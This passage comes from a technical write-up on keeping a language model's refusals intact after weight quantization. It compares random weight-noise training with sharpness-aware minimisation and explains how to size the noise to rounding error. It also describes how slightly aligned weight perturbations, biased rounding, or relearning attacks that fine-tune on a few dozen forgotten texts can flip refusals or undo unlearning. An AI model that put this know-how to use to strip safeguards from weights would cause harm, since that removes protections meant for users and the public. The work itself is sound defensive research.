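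The quadratic formula is least reliable for confident refusals. With $m = 8$ and $\sigma|g| = 3$, it gives a smoothed loss of 0.0018, while the exact average is 0.015, about eight times as large. The loss is almost flat at a margin of 8, so its local curvature does not reflect the 0.4% of draws that push the margin below zero. Training with one draw per step can also miss these draws, because the noise flips the refusal on this prompt only about once in 260 visits, and a short fine-tuning run may visit the prompt only a few times.

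### How little alignment it takes

In the margin model, a perturbation of the same size as the random noise can be far more harmful. Random noise flips 2.3% of refusals with $m = 2$ and $\sigma|g| = 1$. The margin falls fastest along $-g/|g|$, the harmful direction. A perturbation with the noise's typical norm, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and cosine $c$ with the harmful direction lowers the margin by $c\,\sigma\sqrt{d}\,|g|$, which is $c\sqrt{d}$ for these refusals.

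| Perturbation of norm $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ | Cosine with the harmful direction | Cosine for 8 billion weights | Fall in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, one standard deviation towards harm | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.000011 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly aligned | $3/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.000034 | 3 | −1 |
| Fully aligned | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt{d}$ ≈ 89,000 | about −89,000 |

The slightly aligned perturbation flips every refusal of this kind, although its angle to the harmful direction is almost exactly 90 degrees, which would normally suggest that it is unrelated to refusal. Random noise reaches that much alignment in only about one draw in 740. A slight bias in a quantizer's rounding would be enough to cause this kind of damage, even if the quantizer wasn't designed to target refusal. Kaya's matched perturbations help test on quantized models whether real rounding errors have such a bias.

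The last row shouldn't be taken literally, since the linear approximation fails long before the margin moves by 89,000. But it shows that no model could keep refusing under the worst perturbation with the same norm as the noise, which is why nobody trains against it.

### The sharpness-aware step

The standard method of worst-case training is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). It aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights,

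$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta).$$

Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so SAM treats the loss as linear over that distance. The loss then increases fastest in the direction of the gradient, and one update goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ at the clean weights.
2. Move the weights uphill by a distance $\rho$, adding $\delta = \rho\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$.
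3. Compute a second gradient at $\theta + \delta$, using the same batch of examples.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it with the second gradient.

Worst-case perturbation needs as many passes as the mixed noisy and clean loss, but its second gradient can't start until the first has finished. It therefore roughly doubles training time, even with spare hardware.

For a single harmful prompt, the gradient of the refusal loss is $-p\,g$, so SAM's uphill step points exactly in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by $\rho|g|$. A typical noise draw shifts the margin by $\sigma|g|$, so SAM's radius $\rho$ should be compared with the noise scale $\sigma$, not with the total norm of the noise. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of scale 0.005 has a norm of about 418. A SAM step of length 0.005 is about 84,000 times shorter but shifts the margin as much as a one-standard-deviation draw.

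At that radius, SAM still raises the loss more than random noise does on average, because its step always lowers the margin, while half of all noise draws raise it. With $m = 2$ and a shift of 1, the loss is 0.127 without perturbation, 0.183 on average under the noise, and 0.313 after a SAM step.

### Largest and average curvature

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains in the second-order Taylor expansion of the change in loss. The most harmful perturbation of norm $\rho$ then raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) derives this quantity from the same expansion as an upper bound on the curvature term. Random noise of the same norm raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/d$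 on average, where $d$ is the number of weights. Training with noise therefore penalises the mean eigenvalue, $\operatorname{tr}(H)/d$, whereas worst-case training penalises the largest.

The largest curvature and the average curvature can be very different. Suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss has curvature 10 in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. The largest curvature is 10 and the average is 0.001. Random noise would have to be 100 times as long as the worst perturbation to raise the loss by the same amount.

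For refusal, the difference between random noise and worst-case perturbation matters most when the same weights support many refusals. Suppose two models each refuse 1,000 harmful prompts, with equal margins and equally large margin gradients. In the first model the gradients are perpendicular to one another, and in the second they all point the same way. The trace penalty is the same for both because it only adds up the squared gradient lengths, but the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 times as large in the second model. If random noise flips 2.3% of refusals on average, the first model will lose about 23 refusals under almost any draw, while the second will usually lose none and occasionally lose all 1,000. Quantization applies one fixed error to the weights, so users get the result of that error, not the average over many draws. Worst-case training penalizes the second model more than the first,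 but training on the average over noise penalizes them equally.

Which measure of curvature SAM lowers depends on how many examples each gradient uses. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian when each gradient uses the whole dataset. When each gradient uses a single example, SAM lowers the trace instead, as random noise does. Their example is a four-weight loss, $F_1x_3^2 + F_2x_4^2$, where $F_1$ is larger than $F_2$ and both depend on the other two weights. SAM on the full loss settled where $F_1$ was smallest, and the single-example version settled where $F_1 + F_2$ was smallest. The theorems assume a very small radius and learning rate, and weights that have already reached a connected set of minima. They don't cover the intermediate batch sizes used in ordinary fine-tuning.

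The full-batch result depends on the gradient gradually turning towards the direction of largest curvature. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) likewise links the reduction in curvature to how well the gradient aligns with that direction. It proposes Eigen-SAM, a variant that occasionally estimates the direction of largest curvature and adds the part of it that the gradient misses.

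Even where SAM and random noise both reduce the trace, SAM may reduce it much faster. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) finds that a gradient-based perturbation pushes towards lower trace $d/n$ times as strongly as random noise does, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of training examples. Once the model fits its $n$ examples, the loss has curvature in only about $n$ directions. Random noise is spread over all $d$ directions, most of them flat, while a gradient lies entirely within the curved ones. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, including that the model's outputs on different examples have perpendicular gradients.

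*G-TRACER* (2023) points out that rescaling the weights can change both measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue, without changing what the network computes. In many networks, for example, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output the same. Noise of fixed size is then ten times weaker relative to the weights in the enlarged layer and ten times stronger in the other. Sizing the noise, or the worst-case step, relative to each layer's weights removes this effect. It also makes the perturbation more like round-to-nearest, because the quantizer's steps scale with the weights.

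### Comparisons on image classifiers

Researchers first compared random and worst-case perturbation on image classifiers, mostly to improve accuracy on new images. These experiments did not test refusal or quantization, but they measured how much larger random noise must be than a worst-case perturbation to have a similar effect.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) trains image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to both the pixels and the weights. The weight change is a worst-case perturbation, limited to a fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's norm. A worst-case perturbation raised the loss sharply at $\gamma = 0.005$, whereas random noise did so only at $\gamma = 1$, when it was as large as the weights. Training with random noise barely improved robustness up to $\gamma = 0.3$ and harmed it from 0.6 upward. Training with worst-case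 weight perturbations raised the best accuracy on altered images from 52.79% to 55.39%. It took only about 8% longer because the existing training already used ten gradient steps to alter each batch of images.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2024 work on random weight perturbation, the source of the mixed noisy and clean loss. On a trained ResNet-18, random noise needed roughly 100 times the norm of the worst-case step to raise the loss by the same amount. The linear margin model predicts a ratio of $\sqrt{d}$, or over 3,000 for a network with 11 million weights. The smaller ratio isn't surprising, because the gradient of a well-trained network is close to zero and curvature causes most of the increase in loss. Large noise also moves the weights far outside the region where a linear model applies.

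The need for larger noise didn't prevent it from working well in ordinary accuracy tests. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.51 | 63.66 | 76.62 |
| SAM | 84.68 | 64.83 | 77.15 |
| Random noise alone | 83.67 | 63.67 | 76.77 |
| Random noise plus clean loss | 84.37 | 65.67 | 77.82 |

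SAM beat noise alone in all three settings but used twice the computation. The mixture beat SAM in two of them, with the same computation as SAM and about half the training time. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, reported gains of up to 1.1 points over SAM on ImageNet with a similar mixture.

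Two further results from the 2024 experiments are more relevant to quantization than the accuracy figures. Networks trained with noise alone looked flatter than SAM's when plotted along random directions, but their largest Hessian eigenvalue was much higher. The theory predicts this, because noise training flattens the typical direction but can leave a few steep ones. Adding the clean loss and adapting the noise to past gradients brought the largest eigenvalue below SAM's, so noise training can avoid this weakness. Li and colleagues suspected that training with noise alone had kept the weights from settling into a precise minimum.

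In the other result, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, almost the level of ordinary training, when SAM computed its uphill step on one batch and its second gradient on another. A direction that harmed one batch acted like weak noise on the next. In refusal training, SAM could therefore protect against perturbations that harm the prompts in each batch but not against those that harm other prompts. Neither random noise nor the error of a finished quantizer depends on the batch.

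### A comparison on unlearning

The closest comparison in language models concerns unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Unlearning is meant to leave the model unable to answer, whereas a model that refuses still has the knowledge but declines to give it. The results still have some bearing on refusal, because developers add both behaviours late in training and small weight changes can undo them.

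In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B-beta to forget hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 20 to 60 of the texts it was supposed to forget. They scored forgetting as one minus the model's accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test, so a score of about 0.75 means the model is guessing.

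One version used SAM's uphill step on the forgetting loss. Another used randomised smoothing, which trains with Gaussian weight noise. The perturbation size was tuned separately for each method, so the results compare the methods at their tuned settings rather than at equal norms. In both versions, the loss that preserves other abilities was computed at the clean weights.

| Training | No attack | 20 texts, one pass | 40 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
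|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| With random noise | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

After the mildest attack, noise preserved 8 points more forgetting than ordinary unlearning, and SAM preserved 13 points more. With 40 texts, noise and SAM were equal. After three passes over 20 texts, noise was 5 points ahead of ordinary unlearning and SAM was 22 ahead. Random noise protected against a small directed change but gave little protection against a sustained one. Both methods also reduced general knowledge by 2 or 3 points.

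The attack favours SAM because fine-tuning on the forgotten texts moves the weights in a direction chosen to undo the unlearning, and SAM trains against nearly the same direction. Quantization isn't designed to undo unlearning, so the gap between SAM and noise may be much smaller when the weights are rounded. Fan and colleagues didn't quantize the models, so they didn't test this.

Fan and colleagues averaged three noise draws per update, so random noise required three gradients on the forgetting examples, compared with two for SAM. A single draw would have taken less compute, but it might also have given less protection.

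The reason for SAM's advantage is not settled. To first order, SAM adds $\rho\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss, so penalising the gradient's norm directly should give a similar result. Fan and colleagues tried that, and forgetting after three passes was 0.43, about the same as with noise and far below SAM's 0.59. Penalising how much the gradient changes along its own direction, a form of curvature, gave 0.52. Curvature therefore seems to account for more of the benefit than the gradient's size. But the theorems of Wen and colleagues are a poor guide to such short training. They describe curvature falling over about $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a learning rate of at most 0.00001, as in these experiments, that would be at least a billion steps, ignoring constant factors, whereas the unlearning took 125 steps.

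SAM also needed a carefully chosen radius. In a separate test with passages from the Harry Potter books, Fan and colleagues measured how much text a model could reproduce after a relearning attack. The score was 67.52 with ordinary unlearning and 58.38 with SAM at $\rho = 0.01$. A radius of 0.001 gave no protection by this measure, with a score of 70.9. A radius of 0.1 lowered the score to 52.96, but the model's knowledge of material it was meant to keep fell from 35.48 to 23.91.

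One unlearning method trains only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32. The unlearning held up better against relearning when SAM perturbed layers 1 to 7 than when it perturbed only those three. This supports adding noise to every layer that will be quantized, even if safety fine-tuning updates only some of them.

In the result most relevant to refusal, Fan and colleagues attacked the models with optimised strings of text and left the weights alone. Ordinary unlearning lost much of its effect, while the versions trained with noise and with SAM lost none. Ordinary unlearning had barely changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, and smoothing corrected this. Refusal training often has the opposite weakness, since it changes the first few tokens and little after them. It is unclear whether noise would spread refusal further into the reply.

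### The case for each method

Unlike random noise, worst-case training can in principle guarantee a limit on the loss after quantization. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) start from the fact that round-to-nearest moves each weight by at most half a quantization step, so the quantized weights always lie in a box around the original weights. If the box used in training is large enough to contain them, the quantized model's loss can't exceed the highest loss inside the box. Keeping that highest loss low would therefore keep the quantized loss low, whatever pattern the rounding error has.

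The guarantee holds only if training finds the exact maximum. Xu and Singh approximate it with gradient steps, which can miss the worst point, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they trained. The box also contains errors far worse than any quantizer is likely to make. At its worst corner, every weight is off by the full half-step in the most harmful direction. Under the margin model, the resulting shift for an 8-billion-weight model is up to about 100,000 times that from a typical random error. GPTQ can also produce weights outside the box, because it adjusts weights to compensate for earlier rounding before it rounds them.

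Xu and Singh tested small image classifiers with 8-bit weights. On CIFAR-10, quantization lowered the accuracy of the network trained with their method from 75.78% to 71.24%. A comparison network trained without weight perturbation fell from 79.21% to 68.28%. The difference is hard to interpret because the comparison network did even worse with 16-bit weights, at 67.18%, although 16-bit rounding normally has almost no effect. Something other than rounding error may have lowered its accuracy. They also didn't test random noise, so the experiment can't show whether the worst-case direction was necessary.

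A more practical argument for SAM is that it perturbs the weights in a harmful direction at every step, while random noise of the same scale threatens a confident refusal only once in hundreds of steps. SAM is also more likely to discourage a model from relying on the same few weights for many refusals. A developer who worries about GPTQ or AWQ, which use sample text to shape their errors, has more reason to compute the second gradient that SAM requires.

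Random noise is the better match if rounding errors align with the harmful direction about as often as chance would predict. Its perturbation can have the same norm as the real error, so training also exposes the model to the combined effect of many small disturbances across the network. A SAM step is thousands of times shorter and leaves most of those directions untested. Noise doesn't depend on the current batch, a single draw adds almost no compute, and mixing the noisy loss with the clean loss did as well as SAM or better in most of the vision tests.

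A developer could also combine the methods by using full-size noise for most updates and an occasional SAM step on the harmful prompts, with a radius of two or three times the noise scale. In the margin model, that radius lowers the margin by as much as a two- or three-standard-deviation noise draw. If one update in ten included the extra gradient, computation would rise by about 10% instead of doubling. No one has published a test of this schedule on refusal, so a developer would need to compare it with noise alone on quantized copies.

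## Matching the noise scale to rounding error

For an evenly spaced quantizer, a developer can estimate the rounding error from the step size before anyone quantizes the model, and set the noise scale to match.

### From step size to noise scale

Suppose a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighbouring stored values. Rounding it to the nearer one produces an error $e$ that is equally likely to be anything from $-\Delta/2$ to $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the step size. The error averages zero, and its variance is

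$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29 of a step. For a group of weights that a quantizer rounds to $b$ bits between the group's smallest and largest values, the matching noise scale is

$$\sigma = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{(2^b - 1)\sqrt{12}}.$$

The eight weights in the rounding example at the start had a step size of 0.020. The formula predicts a root-mean-square error of 0.0058, and the actual value is 0.0055. The prediction is slightly high because the largest and smallest weights fall exactly on stored values and have no error. This effect is smaller in bigger groups.

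A more realistic group has 64 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the range from smallest to largest is typically about 0.094. The last column of the table shows the same group with one of the 64 weights replaced by an outlier of 0.2, which widens the range to about 0.247.

| Bits | Step size | Matching noise scale | Noise as a share of the weight spread | Noise scale with one outlier |
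|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0134 | 0.0039 | 19% | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0018 | 9% | 0.0048 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.0003 |

The outlier makes the error on the other 63 weights 2.6 times as large. At 4 bits, this group has a larger error than an ordinary group has at 3 bits.

A single noise scale for the whole model can't allow for this. If one group in a hundred contained such an outlier, the root-mean-square error over all the weights at 4 bits would be 0.0019, almost the same as without outliers. Noise of that size would suit most groups but be 2.5 times too small for the ones that rounding damages most. The same noise would also be about twice the rounding error in a layer whose weights have a spread of 0.01, and about half the rounding error in a layer with a spread of 0.04. The developer should therefore calculate the noise scale separately for each group or row.

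Rounding error also grows with the size of the group. Some quantizers use one step size for a whole row, and a row of 4,096 such weights has a typical range of about 0.145, which raises the 4-bit error from 0.0018 to 0.0028. Flat-LoRA's 5% noise is a little over half the 9% that 4-bit rounding produces in the 64-weight example. That setting was meant to improve ordinary accuracy, and it would probably be too low for 4-bit quantization.

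Weight ranges change during training. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), an early study of noise training for analog chips, sets the noise in proportion to each layer's largest weight and recalculates it after every update. Safety fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less than training from scratch, so recalculating the ranges every few hundred steps would probably be enough.

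### Where the rule breaks down

Peters, Fournarakis and colleagues (2023) note in *QBitOpt* that the step-size rule holds exactly only under certain conditions, one of which is that the stored values are close together compared with the spread of the weights. At 4 bits, the step in the example is less than a third of the spread, so the rule works well. At 1 bit, the only stored values would be −0.047 and 0.047, and most weights would be far from both. The actual error would be about 0.033 instead of the predicted 0.027. Rounding would also push every weight away from zero, which random noise doesn't do.

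On coarse grids that include zero, noise can flip a weight's sign, while rounding can only preserve the sign or turn the weight into zero. In symmetric 2-bit quantization, the step size equals the largest weight, so noise of matching size flips the signs of many weights. Qiu and colleagues found that this hurt accuracy compared with a version that prevented the flips. They regard stable noise training at 2 bits and below as an open problem.

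The rule also assumes that the quantizer's range covers every weight. Some quantizers deliberately choose a narrower range and clip the weights outside it to the nearest end. Shin, So and colleagues (2022), in *NIPQ*, explain that a range stretched to include outliers wastes stored values that could represent the other weights more accurately. In the 64-weight example, clipping the outlier from 0.2 to 0.047 would leave the other weights with their usual 4-bit error of 0.0018, but the outlier would have an error of 0.153, about 85 times as large. Clipping errors always point towards zero, too. Random noise of any reasonable size would almost never imitate this, so Shin and colleagues clip first and add noise only to values within the range:

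$$\tilde Q(w) = \begin{cases} w + \epsilon\,\Delta & \text{if } |w| < \alpha,\\ \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(w) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the clipping limit and $\epsilon$ is random noise measured in steps. They show that if $\epsilon$ follows the distribution of the real rounding errors, the gradients for the clipping limit and the bit width match those of the actual quantizer.

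In non-uniform formats, the step size varies. One 4-bit floating-point format stores 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times a scale, along with their negatives. The gap between neighboring values is four times as large at the top of the range as near zero, and so is the typical rounding error. One noise scale per group would therefore disturb small weights too much and large ones too little. A developer targeting this format can apply the rule to each weight separately, using the gap between the stored values on either side of it.

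### Pseudo-quantization noise

Researchers call random noise of this size pseudo-quantization noise. The idea comes from the study of analog-to-digital converters, where engineers had formalised it by 1996. Défossez, Adi and Synnaeve (2021), in *Differentiable Model Compression via Pseudo Quantization Noise*, used it as a complete replacement for rounding during training. Their method, DiffQ, first rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1. It then replaces the rounded weight with

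$$\tilde Q(w, b) = w + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,U[-1, 1], \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{2^b - 1},$$

where $U[-1,1]$ is a uniform random number between −1 and 1. This expression changes smoothly with $b$, so training can also learn how many bits each group of weights needs.

A 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles had a perplexity of 18.1 without quantization. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, its perplexity was 29.9 with ordinary straight-through training and 18.6 with DiffQ, which also produced a slightly smaller file. But DiffQ's advantage came partly from giving more bits to the groups of weights that needed them. Défossez and colleagues also compared the methods at fixed bit widths, which isolates the effect of noise. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100. The "learned step" column shows a version of straight-through training that also learns the step size.

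| Network and bits | Unquantized | Straight-through | Learned step | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | 77.9 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| WideResNet, 4 bits | 76.2 | 75.5 | 56.5 | 76.9 |
| MobileNet, 4 bits | 68.1 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| ResNet-18, 2 bits | 77.9 | 58.7 | 77.5 | 66.6 |
| WideResNet, 2 bits | 76.2 | 46.5 | 40.9 | 72.8 |
| MobileNet, 2 bits | 68.1 | 10.9 | 64.9 | 17.2 |

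At 4 bits, noise performed about as well as plain straight-through rounding or slightly better. At 2 bits, it was clearly better than plain rounding on all three networks but much worse than the learned step on two of them. Peters and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no concrete evidence that noise outperforms rounding. For an open-weight model, roughly matching rounding at 4 bits would be enough, because the developer usually doesn't know which quantizer to simulate. These results concern image classification, so they don't show whether a refusal would survive equally well.

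In 2023, Qiu and colleagues made the noise depend on the weights in each row. Their method, RAND, replaces row $W_i$ with

$$W_i + c\,\|W_i\|_p\,Z_i,$$

where every entry of $Z_i$ is uniform between −½ and ½. With $p = \infty$, the norm is the largest absolute weight in the row, and $c = 1/(2^{b-1}-1)$ makes the noise exactly one step wide for a symmetric quantizer. At 4 bits there are seven steps on each side of zero. An outlier of 0.2 therefore gives a step of 0.029 and an error of 0.0082, well above the 0.0048 for a quantizer that fits its range to both ends of the group.

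Their tests on a large speech recognition model are direct evidence against using a single global noise scale. After 4-bit quantization, the word error rate on long recordings was 27.1% without noise training, 20.6% with the same amount of Gaussian noise on every weight, and 15.6% with RAND. Better-matched noise explains only part of the improvement from 20.6% to 15.6%, because RAND also shrinks the largest weights. Even badly matched noise removed more than half of the error that 4-bit rounding had added.

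Ahn and Yoo (2025), in *Gaussian Weight Sampling for Scalable, Efficient and Stable Pseudo-Quantization Training*, applied the idea to training language models from scratch. They divide each weight matrix into blocks of 32 by 32 and use

$$\hat w = w + R\,\max(|w|)\,2^{1-b},$$

where the maximum is over the block and $R$ is a Gaussian random number, halved and rounded to a whole number. In their fast version, $R$ is zero about 72% of the time, usually ±1 otherwise, and very occasionally ±2. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.54 steps, nearly twice that of real rounding error.

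Noise made of whole steps survives low-precision arithmetic better. In the 64-weight example, noise matched to 8-bit rounding is about 0.0001, small enough for bfloat16 arithmetic to lose or distort much of it. Whole-step noise is also quick to generate, slowing training by about 3% on average, compared with 22% for uniform noise. With noise, a Llama 2 model with 134 million weights reached a lower training loss than without it, while one with a billion weights reached a slightly higher loss. Training loss doesn't measure how well these models would perform after actual rounding, so the experiment is better evidence of how noise affects training than of how well it protects against rounding.

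### Uniform and Gaussian noise of equal variance

Uniform and Gaussian noise with the same variance penalize curvature equally to second order. They differ mainly in the tails, since about 8% of Gaussian draws exceed half a step. This should rarely matter for refusal, because the refusal margin depends on the sum of millions of small disturbances, which is close to normal under either distribution unless a few weights dominate it.

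Défossez and colleagues seem to have found a much bigger difference. In one experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.9% with uniform noise and 93.6% with Gaussian noise. But their Gaussian noise had three times the variance, so the comparison tests the size of the noise as well as its shape. Size could matter because DiffQ can learn a fractional number of bits, which it rounds to a whole number at the end. Rounding from 2.5 bits to 2, for instance, makes the step 55% larger than it was in training. The Gaussian noise had a 73% larger standard deviation than the uniform noise, enough to cover that increase. The models in this experiment were about the size of 2-bit copies, and rounding the number of bits changes the step most when there are few bits. The result therefore supports setting the noise above the expected rounding error more than it supports making the noise Gaussian.

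### Equal weight error, different effects

Noise that matches the weight error in size won't necessarily have the same effect on the model's output, especially if the quantizer adjusts some weights to offset the rounding error in others. Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs that are always equal, each by a weight of 0.009, and the nearest stored values are 0 and 0.02. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0, so the neuron's output is too low by 0.018 times the input. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but adds the missing 0.009 to the second, which becomes 0.018 and rounds to 0.02. The output is then too high by only 0.002 times the input.

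In this example, GPTQ's weight error is slightly larger than that of round-to-nearest, with a root-mean-square size of 0.010 instead of 0.009, but its output error is nine times smaller. Independent noise of scale 0.010 would typically change the output by 0.014 times the input, seven times as much as GPTQ does. If AWQ doubles a weight before rounding and halves the result afterwards, the error on that weight is about half as large, provided that the step size stays the same. The weights AWQ protects this way would then need less noise than the step-size rule gives.

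One alternative is to match the error in each layer's output. The developer quantizes a copy of the model, runs some text through it and records how far each layer's output moves for the same input. If $E$ is the error in a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $x$ is the layer's input, random noise causes the same average squared output error when

$$\sigma_{\text{out}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|Ex\|^2}{m\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}}.$$

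For the neuron above, this gives 0.0014 for GPTQ and 0.0127 for round-to-nearest.

GPTQ rounds weights so that the errors cancel on its calibration text, which is often ordinary prose. The errors may cancel less well on harmful requests, which can produce different activations. The developer should therefore measure the output error on harmful requests and borderline harmless ones as well as on the calibration text, and use the larger estimate.

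Another alternative is to match the increase in the loss. For random error with the step-size variance, the expected increase is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{h_i\,\Delta_i^2}{24},$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss for weight $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is its step size. Peters and colleagues minimise a sum of this form to decide which layers should get more bits, and estimate the curvature from squared gradients because computing it directly is expensive. To choose a noise scale, a developer can skip the curvature and simply measure both losses. If a quantized copy raises the refusal loss by 0.08 and noise of scale 0.0018 raises it by 0.02, the quadratic approximation suggests doubling the noise to 0.0036.

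This method can fail because its approximation assumes that the first-order change in the loss averages to zero, which is true over many noise draws but not for the one fixed error that a quantizer produces. Quantization might even lower the loss, in which case no noise scale matches it. Changes in the refusal margin would also be a more sensitive measure than changes in the loss, which is almost flat for confident refusals.

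Output matching and loss matching both require a particular quantizer, so they tie the training partly to one format. The step-size rule is a better default for a model that other people will quantize. The developer can then measure output errors and refusal margins on a few common quantized versions to check whether the default noise scale is far off.

### Evidence from faulty and analog hardware

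Hardware researchers have tested what happens when the noise during deployment is larger or smaller than the noise in training. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues studied chips that save energy by running their memory at low voltage, which randomly flips some stored bits. This disturbs the weights more than rounding does, because a flipped bit can move a weight by half the quantizer's range. With 8-bit weights and a 1% bit error rate, about 8% of the weights are affected.

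The table shows test errors on CIFAR-10 in percent. Image classifiers were trained with random bit errors at a rate of 1% and tested at several rates. Both versions in the table also limited the size of the weights.

| Weights and training | 0.5% bit errors in use | 1% bit errors in use | 1.5% bit errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, no bit errors in training | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| 8 bits, 1% bit errors in training | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
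| 4 bits, no bit errors in training | 7.71 | 10.62 | 15.79 |
| 4 bits, 1% bit errors in training | 7.04 | 8.34 | 9.77 |

Training with a 1% bit-flip rate helped at all three test rates, so the training rate didn't have to match the test rate exactly. It helped most at 1.5%, a higher rate than in training. Test error without bit flips rose by only about 0.1 points.

Training on one fixed pattern of errors worked much less well. A network trained with the same 2.5% of bits flipped every time had a test error of 7.87% under that pattern, but 14.14% when Stutz and colleagues flipped only a subset of those bits, at a rate of 1%. The network had apparently come to depend on the errors it was trained with. A similar version had an error of 61.59% on new random patterns at the 2.5% rate.

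Training against one quantizer can cause a milder version of the same problem. Qiu and colleagues trained a speech model with 4-bit straight-through rounding and measured a word error rate of 5.0% at 4 bits but 5.2% at 8 bits, although 8-bit rounding is much finer. With RAND's noise, the rates were 4.9% at 4 bits and 4.8% at 8 bits. Shrinking the largest weights during straight-through training also removed the problem.

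The benefit of training with random bit errors also carried over to real chips, but it depended on the pattern of errors. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with 1.5% random bit errors and tested it on error maps from two chips. On the first chip, where the errors were close to random, the network had a test error of 9.37% with 2.75% of bits flipped. On the second, where the errors lined up in columns and mostly turned zeros into ones, it had a test error of 9.00% with 1.08% of bits flipped. The structured errors did about as much damage as random ones that were two and a half times as frequent. A developer who expects structured rounding errors therefore has some reason to use more noise than the step-size rule suggests.

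Büchel et al. (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, trained language models to withstand the noise of analog chips, which store weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance. They found that, as a by-product, the models could also be quantized for low-precision digital hardware. They adapted Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B using less than 1% as much text as the original pretraining. They report that the adapted models lost about as much performance under analog noise as models prepared for quantization lost with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. This suggests that robustness to one kind of disturbance can carry over to rounding, at least for general capability. However, the training imitated several features of the hardware, so the result can't be attributed to weight noise alone.

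Even when the hardware is known, the best noise scale isn't necessarily the measured one. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) treats weight noise as an adjustable setting rather than a physical constant of the chip, and uses 6.7% after testing several levels, as a compromise between accuracy and training cost.

### Choosing a scale for an unknown format

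The simplest approach is to match the training noise to the largest rounding error the developer expects. For a model that people might quantize to 3 bits, this means noise of 0.0039 in an ordinary group, rather than the 0.0018 that is enough for 4 bits. The experiments with bit errors and speech recognition suggest that a model trained at the higher level will usually tolerate the lower one.

Too little noise during training can leave many refusals likely to flip when the model is quantized. In the margin model, suppose training with noise at the 4-bit scale makes each refusal margin three times the typical shift under that noise. About 0.13% of refusals would then flip at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the quantization steps are 15/7 times as large, so the margin is only 1.4 times the typical shift and about 8% of refusals would flip.

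Too much noise makes the task harder to learn and can damage the model's other abilities. If the rounding errors are independent, they change a neuron's output by roughly the same proportion as they change its weights, which is about 9% at 4 bits, 19% at 3 bits and 45% at 2 bits. These changes then pass through dozens of layers. Training with noise matched to 2-bit rounding could therefore impair the full-precision model, and it's possible that nobody would use a 2-bit copy. Défossez and colleagues found that allowing fewer than 2 bits made training unstable for most of their models.

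A developer could instead draw a bit width at random for each step and use the corresponding noise. Shin and colleagues do something similar, switching randomly between neighbouring whole numbers of bits. The model then trains under the harshest noise on only some steps, but when the noise is small, only its average variance matters. In the 64-weight example, if the developer draws 3, 4 and 8 bits equally often, the average variance is the same as with constant noise of 0.0025, and the 3-bit steps contribute 82% of it. Varying the scale has a distinct effect only when the noise is large enough for the quadratic approximation to fail.

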